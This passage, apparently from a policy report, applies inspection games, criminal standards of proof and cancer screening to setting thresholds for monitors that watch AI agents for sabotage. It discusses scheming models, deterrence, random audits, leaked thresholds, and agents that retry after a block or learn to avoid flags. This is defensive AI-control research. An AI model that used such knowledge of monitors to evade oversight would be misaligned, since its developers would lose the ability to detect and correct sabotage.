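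The sabotage rate in this game equals the cut-off probability from the expected-cost rule, 1 / (1 + R), once R allows for the cost of reviewing real sabotage. A company with a higher R ends up with less sabotage, because the agent has to take account of how readily the company would inspect. The company doesn't end up inspecting more sessions.

These rates are not reliable forecasts, because they require both sides to know each other's payoffs and to randomise at exactly the right frequency. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), a published debate about the model, Bianco objects that the game should be repeated instead of played once. His objection is fairly strong for a company that runs 100,000 sessions a day. Over many rounds, an inspector can build a reputation for inspecting, which changes the game much as a promise would.

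### If the inspector commits first

Suppose the company announces that it will inspect slightly more than 12.5% of sessions, and the agent believes it. Sabotage would now leave the agent worse off on average, so the agent stops. Van Binsbergen and Marx note the same effect with the firm and the worker.

Without commitment, the company spends $625,000 a day to review 12,500 sessions and suffers about 6.25 acts of sabotage. It detects a tenth of them, and the rest do about $5.6 million of harm. With commitment, it pays for almost the same number of reviews and suffers no sabotage.

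But the promise is hard to keep, because once sabotage has stopped, every review finds nothing, and a manager looking for savings will notice that the company spends $625,000 a day reviewing clean sessions. If the company quietly cuts the reviews and the agent finds out, the sabotage comes back. To commit to an inspection rate, the company therefore has to prevent anyone who wants to lower it after a quiet year from doing so.

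A monitor lets the company deter sabotage with fewer inspections, because it can limit them to what the monitor flags. In Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's solution, as van Binsbergen and Marx restate it, the firm investigates every flag and nothing else, and sets the software so that its catch rate equals the user's gain divided by the penalty. The penalty there includes the lost gain, so with g = 1 and L = 9 the penalty is 10 and the catch rate is 10%. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the sabotage they see, the monitor has to flag 12.5% of all sabotage for 10% to be caught.

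Both settings of the company's monitor go far beyond that. Setting B flags 70% of sabotage and reviewers recognise 80% of what is flagged, so 56% is caught. This deters any agent that would lose at least 0.79 times as much if caught as it stands to gain. Setting A catches 72%, which lowers that threshold to 0.39. Its 900 extra false alarms a day therefore add deterrence only for agents whose ratio of loss to gain is between 0.39 and 0.79. At $1 million an act, A was the better setting under the expected-cost rule, but if the agent has much to lose, B already stops the sabotage and A is too sensitive.

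False alarms can weaken deterrence as well as waste money. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, analysed an inspector who announces a test in advance and can't avoid some false alarms. If a false alarm costs an honest agent f, and the false alarm rate is α, good behaviour has a cost too. The detection rate needed for deterrence rises from g / (g + L) to

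(g + αf) / (g + L).

If the developer treats every flagged agent as guilty, f is 9, the same as L. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the required detection rate then rises from 10% to 19%, because an agent that may lose its access whatever it does has less reason to behave well.

The inspector's own losses don't appear in this formula. Given how well the monitor separates sabotage from ordinary work, the best false alarm rate depends only on the agent's gains and losses. R determines only whether deterrence is worthwhile. This is the biggest difference from the expected-cost rule, under which R and the base rate determine the best rate for a given monitor.

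A monitor too weak to deter sabotage may be worse than none. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) cites earlier work in which intrusion detection had positive value only when it deterred hackers, and finds that a badly configured system can leave a firm worse off. In the inspection game, reviewers with a weak monitor focus on flagged sessions, and random checks on the others become worthwhile only once sabotage there reaches the break-even rate. Together with the sabotage that the monitor flags, this brings the total above what it was without a monitor.

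### What an AI model could lose

Deterrence works on people because they lose money, liberty or a career when they are caught. It is less obvious what L would be for an AI model. A developer that catches a model committing sabotage can block the action, remove the model's access, retrain it or withdraw it. These responses are losses to the model only if they would frustrate aims it has beyond the current task. An agent that cuts corners just to finish its current task loses only the shortcut.

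| L as a multiple of g | Inspection rate needed when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 125%, which is impossible |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 12.5% |
| 99 | 1.25% |

If L is less than a quarter of g, inspecting every session won't deter the agent, so the company can only try to catch each act. The expected-cost rule then applies again, and the company can treat the base rate as fixed until the model changes.

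A scheming model with long-term aims is probably easier to deter than a careless one, since it would lose both its present and later opportunities if caught. But deterrence leaves the aim in place, so a clean record under inspection is weak evidence about how the model would act without inspection. Deterrence also weakens if the developer is about to replace the model anyway, which shrinks L, and a single opportunity might be valuable enough to make g very large.

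The agent's behaviour depends on the inspection rate it expects, not the true one. A company could review every session and deter nothing if the model acted as though nobody checked. The model might form its expectation from its training data, its instructions or having an action blocked earlier in the same session, and the developer may not know which.

It therefore seems reasonable to hope for deterrence but unwise to rely on it. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) sensibly ranks an inspector's aims as deterring violations if possible, then detecting any that still occur with the highest probability and as soon as possible. Inspectors have to rely more on detection with an AI model than they do with people.

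### How fast the system adapts

A system can adapt without weighing any risks, because training can change its behaviour even if it has nothing to lose. How often a company should reset the threshold depends on how quickly that behaviour changes.

An agent can adapt within minutes during a task, because it can try another route as soon as the monitor blocks the first. No committee can revise a threshold that quickly, so the company has to decide beforehand how the system will respond to repeated flags. One such rule is Claude Code's handover to a person. Another is to lower the threshold automatically during a session. If an early flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by ten, the likelihood ratio needed for the next flag falls to a tenth, with no change in R.

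If a developer trains a model to avoid a monitor's flags, the number of flags will fall, but the developer can't tell from the count whether the model has stopped scheming or the monitor has stopped recognising it. The developer should measure the miss rate again after each training run, using cases not used in training. Until then, a fall in flags doesn't justify raising the threshold.

New models arrive every few months, and each may differ from the last in its base rate of scheming and in the scores the monitor gives its ordinary work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. A threshold should therefore expire when its model is replaced. Measuring the new model's miss rate will take a while, so it makes sense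 to start with a sensitive setting and relax it as evidence comes in.

Some changes come without notice, as when a supplier updates a model that a deployer rents. Suppose this happens every T days on average, a full new measurement costs K, and an outdated threshold costs m for each day it stays in place. If the company measures every t days, a change goes unnoticed for about t/2 days, and the daily cost is

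K/t + mt/(2T).

This is lowest when t = √(2KT/m). Suppose a measurement costs $50,000 and an outdated threshold misses two more acts a day, each costing $10,000. If changes come every 100 days, the company should measure about every 22 days. If they come every 25 days, it should measure about every 11, which is only twice as often even though changes come four times as often. If changes come less than five days apart, the formula gives an interval longer than the time between changes. Resetting the threshold can't keep up at that point, and the company needs a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the right threshold.

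Resetting can also do harm if the company bases it on how much sabotage it has caught lately. The company would raise the threshold after a quiet month and lower it after a bad one, which is the same cycle that the firm and the worker go through. A company should reset when its measurements of the monitor change, and treat a quiet month with some suspicion.

### Random audits

A random audit picks sessions by lottery, whatever the monitor's score, and sends them to a reviewer. If a company audits 5% of all acts, the chance that it samples at least one of ten acts of sabotage is

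1 − 0.95^10,

or about 40%. If reviewers recognise 80% of the sabotage they see, the chance of a detection is about 34%. For 50 acts it is 87%, and for a single act only 4%.

On familiar kinds of sabotage, a good monitor does far better than that. But if it scores one act as ordinary work, it will probably score the next nine acts of the same kind that way too. A random audit doesn't depend on what an act looks like, so each further act brings another chance of discovery. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage, and otherwise it is sure to catch at least one of ten acts. Adding the 5% audit raises the chance of discovery from 70% to about 80%.

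Random audits hold up better than a fixed score cutoff when the system adapts, because the chance of selection stays at 5% until somebody changes it, while a shift in behaviour can suddenly make the cutoff obsolete. Audits still depend on the reviewer, and an adapted system may produce work that people find harder to judge. They also do little against a single catastrophic act, for which the company has to rely on limiting the agent's access.

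Auditing 5% of all sessions would take 5,000 reviews a day, about 21 times what the company's ten reviewers can manage. After reading all of setting B's flags, they have time for 133 more reviews. That is enough to audit about one in 750 of all sessions, or 5% of the 2,660 sessions where sabotage would do the most harm. The company can identify those high-harm sessions by what the agent has access to, since a rule based on how suspicious the work looks would share the monitor's weaknesses. It should keep a few audits for the remaining sessions, in case it has misjudged which sessions are most dangerous.

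The timing of audits should be random too. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer period, while the inspected party keeps count of them. With one inspection, two days, and a penalty equal to the gain from an undetected violation, an inspector who always inspected on the first day would leave the second day unguarded. The best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability one third, and otherwise on the second. The violator's average gain is then one third of the gain from an undetected violation, whether they violate on the first day or wait and violate on the second only if the inspection has been used.

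Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to such a schedule, the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. A company should therefore keep some of its review budget until the end of each period. The inspector has no way of knowing how many violations have already succeeded, but the best schedule doesn't depend on that number.

Audits need a deadline as well. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers agreements with a critical time, the longest a violation can go undiscovered before inspection has failed. If, in 30 days, a developer will use a research result to train its next model, an audit of that research has to finish by then, even if a slower audit would be more thorough.

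### What to publish

In Avenhaus and Okada's model, the inspector announces the whole test beforehand, including which results will raise an alarm, and they report that various international safeguards systems work this way. Announcing the test helps with deterrence, since a secret inspection rate can deter only those who guess that it is high. It also makes a commitment harder to abandon, because outsiders can see whether a company is keeping to its published audit rate. A company with a secret threshold could raise it to save money without anyone noticing.

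There is a real argument for keeping the exact alarm threshold secret. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who has to work from data that the other side can manipulate. Knowing the exact threshold makes that manipulation easier. If a company publishes its threshold today, that information may also end up in the training data of the models it monitors next year.

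A company can inform the public without helping the watched system much, because the two have a use for different facts. To judge whether the company has made a reasonable trade, outsiders need its value ratio, its false alarm rate, its estimated miss rate, the share of work it audits and what happens after a flag. They don't need the exact score that triggers a flag, the cases used for testing or the sessions chosen for audit. Random audits work almost as well when their rate is public, since knowing that the company audits 5% of sessions doesn't reveal which ones. The company could share the exact threshold in confidence with an outside inspector, who would check that it matches the published figures.

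A published miss rate is useful only if the testers tried hard to find misses. In Avenhaus and Okada's solution, the inspector picks the test that minimizes the miss rate for the violation hardest to detect. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the testers had prepared their cases. A company that publishes its miss rate should therefore also publish how much effort went into the testing, and plan for the highest rate it measured. It should also assume that its threshold will eventually leak, and choose one that would still be acceptable after a leak.

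## What legal standards of proof show about error ratios

Criminal courts state in advance how much proof they require. That standard reflects a trade-off between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, which people have argued about for centuries. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone gave the best-known version, writing that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He doesn't seem to have meant the number as a measurement. Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, points out that the line comes from a passage urging caution with presumptive evidence, from which a court has to infer guilt. The same passage advises against convicting anyone of murder or manslaughter without a body.

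Other writers chose very different numbers, several of which appear in Walen (2015), *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*. The medieval philosopher Maimonides would have acquitted a thousand guilty people rather than put one innocent person to death. Voltaire preferred to risk saving a guilty man than to condemn an innocent one, but gave no ratio. Otto von Bismarck reportedly thought it better that ten innocent men suffer than that one guilty man escape.

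The U.S. Supreme Court made the choice a constitutional matter in *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, but conceded that the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that guilt is more likely than not. On that finding, the state could have held the boy for up to six years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict anyone of a crime, and also when a child is charged with what would be a crime for an adult. In a separate concurrence, Justice John Marshall Harlan explained the standard as a choice between errors, writing that it is "far worse to convict an innocent man" than to let a guilty one go free.

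### Why a 91% threshold need not give ten to one

A false conviction is a false alarm and a false acquittal is a miss. If one false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals, R is one tenth, and the expected-cost rule gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Under Bismarck's version, R is 10, and a court would convict anyone whose probability of guilt is above about 9%.

Juries that convict when they are at least 91% sure of guilt won't necessarily make ten false acquittals for every false conviction, though many lawyers have assumed they will. In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, DeKay (1996) shows that the ratio also depends on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty.

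Suppose that the evidence at a trial is always strong, moderate or weak, in these proportions.

| Evidence | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 2% |
| Moderate | 30% | 10% |
| Weak | 10% | 88% |

The jurors know these figures and the share of defendants who are guilty, and they convict whenever the probability of guilt is at least 91%. If 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, 240 guilty and 20 innocent people face moderate evidence. The probability of guilt for someone in this group is 92%, so the jurors convict. If only 500 are guilty, 150 guilty and 50 innocent people face moderate evidence. The probability is then 75%, so the jurors acquit.

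| Guilty defendants per 1,000 | Evidence that leads to conviction | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted | False acquittals per false conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Strong | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 800 | Strong or moderate | 80 | 24 | 3.3 |
| 990 | Any | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, so many defendants are guilty that even those with weak evidence against them have a 92% probability of guilt. The jurors convict everyone, so all their errors are false convictions. They have the same values in every row and apply them perfectly.

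Real jurors must presume innocence, so they might ignore the share of defendants who are guilty and convict only on strong evidence. The error ratio would still change, from 20 to 1 with 500 guilty defendants to 80 to 1 with 800.

DeKay thinks the problem is wanting a particular ratio of errors, not using a probability as a threshold. A court can get closer to a target ratio by making more mistakes. In the middle row, freeing another 160 guilty people would bring the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions to exactly ten to one without sparing any innocent people. Walen, citing work by Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan, notes that the ratio may also be impossible to reach. If juries convict 700 of 1,000 defendants and 5% of those convictions are wrong, 35 innocent people are convicted. A ten-to-one ratio would then require 350 false acquittals, but the juries acquitted only 300 people.

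A company could use the same trick if a regulator capped its monitor's outcome ratio. The monitor in the report's opening example, set at 70, raised 200 false alarms and missed two of ten acts of sabotage, an outcome ratio of 100. If the regulator allowed no more than 50, the company could comply by discarding two of the monitor's eight real flags, which would leave 200 false alarms and four missed acts.

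Comparing the changes between two policies avoids the problem. Cullerne Bown gives invented results for two sets of rules applied to the same defendants. One set convicts 560 guilty and 385 innocent people, and the other convicts 288 guilty and 101 innocent. He argues that the law has no agreed way to say which is better, and proposes a measure borrowed from the study of search engines. But anyone willing to state a value ratio can already choose between them. The harsher rules convict 272 more guilty people and 284 more innocent ones, so they are better only for someone who would accept at least 1.04 false convictions for each extra correct one. Blackstone would have accepted at most 0.1, so he would have preferred the milder rules.

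### What the standard is supposed to achieve

Blackstone's ratio implies a 91% threshold, but that doesn't justify the ratio. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, Laudan (2008) rejects it as a basis for the standard of proof. He compares an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone who was falsely acquitted.

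Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. If juries convict only on strong evidence, they convict 10 innocent people and free 200 guilty ones. If prison would have prevented one serious crime for every two guilty people freed, there are 100 victims. If juries also convict on moderate evidence, they convict 60 innocent people, and the number of victims falls to 25. The lower standard means 50 more wrongful convictions and 75 fewer victims, so it is better if a wrongful conviction is less than 1.5 times as bad as being the victim of a serious crime. If prison would have prevented only one such crime for every ten guilty people freed, the lower standard prevents just 15 crimes and is very hard to defend.

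The argument therefore depends on how many guilty people go free and what they do next. Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, objects that Laudan has no suitable argument for his estimate of the number of false acquittals, or for attributing them to the standard of proof. The objection is serious, and it applies equally to anyone who bases a monitor's threshold on a guess at its miss rate.

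*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) starts instead with how people behave before anyone accuses them. The prospect of punishment deters harmful acts, but the prospect of mistaken punishment also discourages harmless ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. Doctors who fear malpractice suits may avoid high-risk patients, and a company may cancel a price promotion because it could look like an attempt to destroy a competitor. The best threshold is where the benefit of slightly more deterrence would equal the harm from the added chilling. This threshold need not correspond to any fixed probability that the defendant is guilty.

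Kaplow also thinks lawyers are too quick to cite high stakes as a reason for strict proof, since high stakes can make false acquittals worse too. He asks whether anybody would run a hospital on the principle that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one who didn't need it. He recommends that treatment decisions weigh gains against losses, as in the expected-cost rule.

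He also shows, more surprisingly, that a stricter standard can lead to more false convictions. Suppose that 100 crimes lead to 100 investigations, each with a 2% chance of convicting an innocent person, so the expected number of false convictions is two. A stricter standard lowers that chance to 1.5%, but weaker deterrence raises the number of crimes and investigations to 160. The expected number of false convictions rises to 2.4.

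That example assumes that a visible crime sets off each investigation. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes investigation from monitoring, where officials such as patrolling police look out for harmful acts, and from auditing, where they examine a random selection. AI companies use all three. Deterrence saves money on investigations because it leaves fewer harmful acts to investigate. For any given rate of detection, the cost of audits grows with all activity, including harmless activity. A standard that works for investigating a known incident therefore may not suit a monitor that reads every session.

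Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, try to explain a strict standard without assuming that convicting the innocent is morally worse. They begin with a result that seems to count against Blackstone, which is that both errors weaken deterrence equally. A false acquittal makes crime safer, and a false conviction makes honesty less safe. If q is the chance that the police bring someone to court, whether guilty or innocent, and c is what punishment costs that person, a rational person commits a crime when the gain exceeds

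q × c × (chance of conviction if guilty − chance of conviction if innocent).

Suppose q is 10% and c is $100,000. Convicting on strong or moderate evidence gives a 90% chance of convicting a guilty person and a 12% chance of convicting an innocent one, which deters any crime worth less than $7,800 to the offender. Convicting only on strong evidence lowers those chances to 60% and 2%, and deters only crimes worth less than $5,800. If deterrence were the only goal, the best standard would therefore be the one with the smallest sum of false conviction and false acquittal rates.

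But punishment harms the person punished and costs the public money for courts and prisons. Near the point where the sum of the error rates is smallest, a slightly stricter standard lowers the rate of false convictions by almost as much as it raises the rate of false acquittals, so deterrence barely changes and fewer people are punished. Raising the standard is worthwhile until the harm from extra crime equals the harm and expense saved on punishment. This doesn't produce the number ten, but it explains why a society that cared only about minimizing total harm and expense might tolerate more false acquittals than false convictions. The best standard is lower when the crime is especially harmful or when punishment involves little harm and expense.

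Kaplow disagrees about costly punishment, arguing that its effect on the standard is ambiguous because stricter proof also leaves more offenders to punish. Rizzolli and Saraceno allow for that and still find that the standard should be stricter than the one with the fewest errors. But in their model everyone who obeys the law runs the same risk of conviction, so nobody can avoid suspicion by giving up a harmless activity, as the doctor can by turning patients away. Kaplow considers models without such activities a poor guide to the standard. He is probably right about AI monitors, because a security researcher can give up using the agent if the monitor keeps stopping legitimate sessions.

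Laudan's disagreement with both is more about evidence. He gives most weight to the crimes that freed offenders commit, while the other two give most weight to the effect on people who haven't yet decided whether to offend. Someone who thinks prison works mainly by keeping dangerous people off the streets will find Laudan's comparison more persuasive. The corresponding question for AI is whether the developer expects to stop further sabotage by withdrawing the model or by deterring the next one.

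Walen objects to letting such benefits decide the standard of proof. If public safety counts, he argues, the right standard for some crimes falls well below 50%, and punishment becomes a "fig leaf" for locking up people who might be dangerous. He thinks the state must first establish that someone deserves punishment, and that the only benefit that counts in setting the standard is giving guilty people what they deserve. He considers that benefit small compared with the harm of punishing an innocent person, which supports a high standard, though not the highest possible. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, examined the justifications for Blackstone's principle and found none fully persuasive.

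### More proof for heavier consequences

American law applies different standards of proof to different decisions. Police may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts rather than a hunch. To make an arrest, they need probable cause, a higher standard but still far below the one for conviction. In court, a preponderance of the evidence is enough for most disputes about money. Clear and convincing evidence is usually required for deportation and, in some places, for accusations of fraud. Only a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

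A developer can use the same principle to respond to weak evidence without treating it as proof. The figures below are invented, and each threshold comes from R, the gain divided by the loss.

| Response | Gain if the suspicion is right | Loss if it is wrong | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the session | $1 million | $50 | 0.005% |
| The company halts the agent's work for a day | $1 million | $20,000 | 2% |
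| The developer withdraws the model | $100 million | $50 million | 33% |
| The developer declares that the model was scheming | $10 million | $40 million | 80% |

The last row covers only the effects that the declaration adds to those of the withdrawal. A correct declaration may lead other developers to check similar models, while a wrong one may lead researchers to redesign their training around a fault that doesn't exist and make people take the next warning less seriously. A developer can therefore withdraw a model that has a 40% chance of scheming and truthfully say that it hasn't established scheming. If it had to prove scheming first, it would have to leave the model in use even though that risk is far too high.

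A response that sounds severe doesn't always need more evidence than a milder one. A mistaken block in Claude Code leads to a single retry, which is probably less of a burden than having a person read the session. It can therefore make sense to block first and review the session afterwards, although police would not normally work in that order.

Each response can also produce the evidence for the next. Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains sabotage and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 100. A flagged session then has about a 1% chance of containing sabotage, which is enough to justify a look. If the reviewer finds something 60 times as common in sabotage as in harmless work, the probability rises to about 38%. If rerunning the agent's work produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, it rises to 92%. The likelihood ratios can be multiplied this way only if each step brings new information.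 A reviewer who reads the same transcript and defers to the monitor's score adds very little.

Careful review can also fail to distinguish sabotage from honest work. The auditors whom Shenoy and colleagues tested were only 1.6 times as likely to flag a sabotaged research project as an honest one. A flag from them would raise a 1% probability of sabotage to 1.6%, which is too low to justify even a one-day halt in the table above.

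### Who decides how much proof is enough

The New York legislature, not the trial judge, set the standard of proof in Winship's case. When the boy's lawyer pointed out that the finding wasn't beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but replied that the statute required only a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court later overruled the legislature. Police who investigate a case and jurors who decide it have no authority to lower the standard because the suspect looks dangerous.

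*Addington v. Texas* (1979) shows how a court chooses a standard of proof. Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness, and after his arrest for threatening his mother, she asked a Texas court to commit him to a hospital indefinitely. He accepted that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The trial judge told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and the jury found against him. An appeals court held that Texas should have proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt, but the Texas Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, clear and convincing evidence.

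In Addington v. Texas, the US Supreme Court rejected the preponderance of the evidence standard for civil commitment because it divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides, and a person who may lose their liberty has much more to lose than the state. Everyone behaves oddly at times, and a jury using too low a standard might commit somebody for a few odd incidents.

The Court gave several reasons for requiring less than the criminal standard of proof. Commitment isn't punishment, and doctors and relatives who keep seeing a patient have repeated chances to correct a mistake. Leaving a seriously ill person untreated also harms that person, whereas a guilty defendant gains from a false acquittal. Finally, the Court doubted that a state could ever prove the case for commitment beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatrists have to interpret behaviour and predict danger, while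 a criminal trial usually decides whether somebody did a particular thing.

A finding of scheming, like a psychiatric diagnosis, depends on interpretation. Logs can establish that an agent deleted a file, but someone has to interpret them to decide whether it was covertly pursuing an aim of its own. A developer that required proof beyond a reasonable doubt might never find scheming, even if it were common. Addington's case suggests a lower standard for reversible precautions, such as suspending a model while researchers test it. The suspension should end on a set date unless somebody renews it, because the argument for a lower standard depends on somebody checking for mistakes.

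*Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the problem of unreliable psychiatric opinion to experts and the legislature. The argument has some force, since poor evidence is normally a reason to hesitate before locking someone up. It applies less strongly to suspending software, but it still counts against lowering the standard for accusing a model merely because the accusation is hard to prove.

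The U.S. Supreme Court later allowed a lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, for indefinitely committing people acquitted of crimes because of insanity (*Jones v. United States*, 1983), since there was less danger of committing them merely for being odd. A developer could similarly require less evidence to suspend a model already confirmed to have committed sabotage, provided it sets this rule before the next incident.

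Setting the rule beforehand matters, whatever the rule is. DeKay quotes *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), in which the Court rejected choosing a standard case by case because the parties must know at the outset how the law divides the risk of error. A company that picks its threshold after seeing which model or customer a flag concerns can pick the one that gives the result it wants.

Courts have been much less willing to state the standard as a number. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2018) collected judges' versions of Blackstone's ratio from all fifty states and the federal courts. They treat these as estimates of how harmful each error is, calculate thresholds from them, and want judges to give jurors the resulting percentage. Walen cites a Nevada court that refused to put a figure on reasonable doubt because it feared this would confuse jurors and lower the prosecution's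 burden. That reluctance is harder to justify for monitors, because a score threshold is already a number, even if few people know what it implies.

People can apply the same standard of proof differently, because its wording doesn't fully determine their decisions. In Addington's case, the Supreme Court admitted that the effect of different standards on jurors' decisions might be unknowable. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, gave the same evidence to people with different attitudes to error. Those who most wanted to avoid false acquittals convicted 58% of the time, compared with 25% for those who most wanted to avoid false convictions. A company that sets one standard for all its reviewers should therefore give them the same test cases and compare their decisions.

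### Whether the public agrees with Blackstone

Harlan described the criminal standard as resting on a "fundamental value determination of our society" that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. Most Americans don't appear to share that value. In Garrett and Mitchell's surveys of more than 12,000 people, 63% rated the two errors as equally harmful, as did majorities of Democrats, Republicans and Independents, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*. When asked about particular crimes, from rape to drunk driving, at least half still thought avoiding both errors was equally important. A sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse.

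Taken literally, rating the two errors equally bad makes R equal to 1 and would justify convicting anyone who is more likely guilty than not. Many respondents would probably reject that standard if asked. "Equally bad" is also an easy answer for people who don't want to accept either error. But the ratings were correlated with behaviour in the mock trials, so they can't be meaningless. In a later study, a defence lawyer's reminder of Blackstone's principle did not make people inclined to convict any less likely to do so.

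In *Experimental Evidence of Type I and Type II Error Tradeoffs* (2025), Hudja and colleagues used a different method and got a different answer. They gave students and members of the public a fixed number of points to allocate to reducing either error. Most prioritized reducing wrongful convictions, without any instruction about reasonable doubt. People may say that two harms are equal and still put more points toward preventing one when they can't prevent both. Participants' choices also depended on how effectively the points reduced each error, so the choices don't measure values alone.

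People's answers also depend on whether the mistakes have already happened. In *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, Rude and Shaddy (2024) asked 150 people about a policy that would punish ten people who didn't deserve it and fail to punish ten who did. Participants could address only one of the two mistakes. Of those told that the mistakes still lay ahead, 60% chose to prevent the failures to punish. Of those told that the mistakes had already happened, only 29% chose to correct those failures, and the rest chose to help the people wrongly punished. A developer that surveyed the public before launching a monitor might find support for a strict setting that would disappear once customers began losing their work to false alarms.

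These results make it hard to defend any ratio by saying that society has already agreed on it. A developer that claims public support for its ratio would need to ask the public about that ratio and explain who is harmed by each kind of error. The results don't show that courts should drop the criminal standard, since constitutional rights are supposed to protect people even when most voters would give them less protection.

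Surveys about verdicts may also be a poor guide to what people think about flags. The Wilson Center's researchers found that people's attitudes to the two errors affected whether, as eyewitnesses, they would identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger trying a door at night. Calling the police is much closer to what a monitor does.

### Where the comparison with a trial breaks down

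Blackstone's ratio is based on the wrong done to an innocent person who loses their freedom and reputation, and Walen's argument depends on what people deserve. Neither justifies requiring 91% certainty before a reviewer opens a transcript, because a flag doesn't punish anybody. A company that used the criminal standard for its flags would ignore nearly all the sabotage it could have caught, in order to spare an agent a review.

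False alarms burden users and reviewers. In a criminal court, a false conviction and a false acquittal usually harm different people. With an AI agent, both errors often affect the same user, because a false alarm stops their task and a missed act of sabotage could destroy their files. That user can sensibly accept more interruptions in return for more safety, whereas nobody can accept a prison sentence on a stranger's behalf. The argument is weaker when missed sabotage would harm outsiders, who benefit from a sensitive monitor without being interrupted by it.

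If a flag leads a reviewer to conclude that an employee planted the instructions behind a harmful act, the employee could lose their job or face prosecution. The company should then apply the standard it uses for any other accusation against staff, and shouldn't treat the monitor's score as proof.

People disagree about whether an AI model has interests that a false accusation could harm. Anyone who thinks it might have them could include that possible harm when weighing the harm of each mistaken response. This would hardly change the threshold for reading a transcript, but it could raise the threshold for retraining or permanently deleting a model. A developer that is unsure could keep a copy of a withdrawn model, which would also let researchers re-examine the accusation later.

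Courts also judge people one at a time, and it would be unjust to convict someone because a relative committed a crime. Copies of an AI model are far more alike than relatives, so a developer can reasonably restrict all of them once investigators trace one copy's sabotage to the training they share. The developer should first rule out a cause specific to that session, such as instructions planted by an outsider.

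## Who sets the threshold in medical screening, banking and policing

Cancer screening programmes, banks and police forces all search large numbers of people or payments for the few that matter. A positive test or an alert usually leads to a closer look rather than a punishment, so these fields resemble AI monitoring more closely than a criminal trial does. The three fields differ in who chooses the threshold. In the UK, an expert committee advises ministers on screening, while banks choose their own settings for detecting money laundering and regulators inspect the results. Police forces run live facial recognition under their own policies, which courts can review.

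### A recommended threshold and an affordable one

The UK National Screening Committee is an independent scientific body that advises ministers in all four UK countries. Its members include an ethicist, a clinical geneticist, a health economist and a representative of patients and the public. It assesses each proposed programme against its *Criteria for a population screening programme*. The test must have an agreed cut-off, the benefits must outweigh harms such as false positives, and enough staff must be available before the programme starts. The criteria also address public pressure for more sensitive tests, and require decisions about sensitivity to be scientifically justifiable to the public.

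Bowel cancer screening has a threshold much like a monitor's. Every two years, people aged 50 to 74 receive a kit and post back a sample of faeces, and a laboratory measures the blood in it. A result above the threshold leads to more tests, often a colonoscopy, which examines the lining of the large bowel.

Modelling for the UK National Screening Committee found that 20 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram, the lowest threshold it considered, was the most cost-effective. The committee's *Bowel cancer Screening* (2018) therefore proposed going as low as possible, but starting at a "manageable threshold" because hospitals could do only so many colonoscopies. Ministers agreed to a reduction. Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test*, counted how many of the 4.9 million samples tested in England in 2023 would have been positive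 at different thresholds.

| Threshold (micrograms per gram) | Positive results | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 88,368 | 1.8% |
| 80 | 120,693 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 342,288 | 7.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 120 to 20 would have almost quadrupled the number of positive results, and hospitals also need colonoscopies for patients who already have symptoms. England stayed at 120 until 2026, when it began moving to 80, and it expects to finish by March 2028. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), the change should produce 36% more positive results and find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) a year. After 25 years, the modellers expect 867 fewer deaths a year.

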